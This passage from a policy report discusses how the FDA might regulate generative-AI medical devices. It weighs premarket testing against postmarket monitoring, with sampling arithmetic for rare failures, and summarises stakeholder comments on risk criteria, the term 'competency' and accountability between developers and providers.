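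The most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before sale tests one version in one population and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted.

A single study does have these limits, but monitoring detects a failure only after patients have been exposed to it. It can also miss rare failures. If one conversation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, a random sample of 200 conversations has an 82% chance of containing none. Clinicians would need to review about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 5% of users write in a particular dialect, a sample of 200 would include only about ten of their conversations. Relying on monitoring is reasonable for a device that gives low-risk information,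 but much less so for one that adjusts insulin doses.

### Replies to the proposals

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports rating risk on two scales but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It fears that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design around categories instead of actual risk. It also wants the criteria to count harm from sending too many people to hospital as well as too few.

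The Chamber also objects to the word "competency". It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, because a general label could imply human-like ability. The concern is fair, since a doctor who passes an examination has abilities that a model with the same score may lack. But most of the ten elements already describe tasks, so the two sides may disagree less than their wording suggests. A manufacturer would still need a minimum for each element, because excellent communication could raise an average score enough to hide a dangerous failure to recognise emergencies.

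Healthcare providers are more concerned with who is responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies held accountable for safety and performance because they consider the makers best equipped to evaluate their tools. MedTech Dive reports that when the FDA asked in 2025 about monitoring AI devices in general, patients called for stronger reporting and medical groups said manufacturers should do it. Device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules.

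The providers have a strong case on updates, because a hospital can't test for a change it doesn't know about. But a manufacturer rarely learns what happens to a patient after the device produces a recommendation. If the FDA makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring, hospitals will still have to supply outcome data and enough patient information to check each subgroup.
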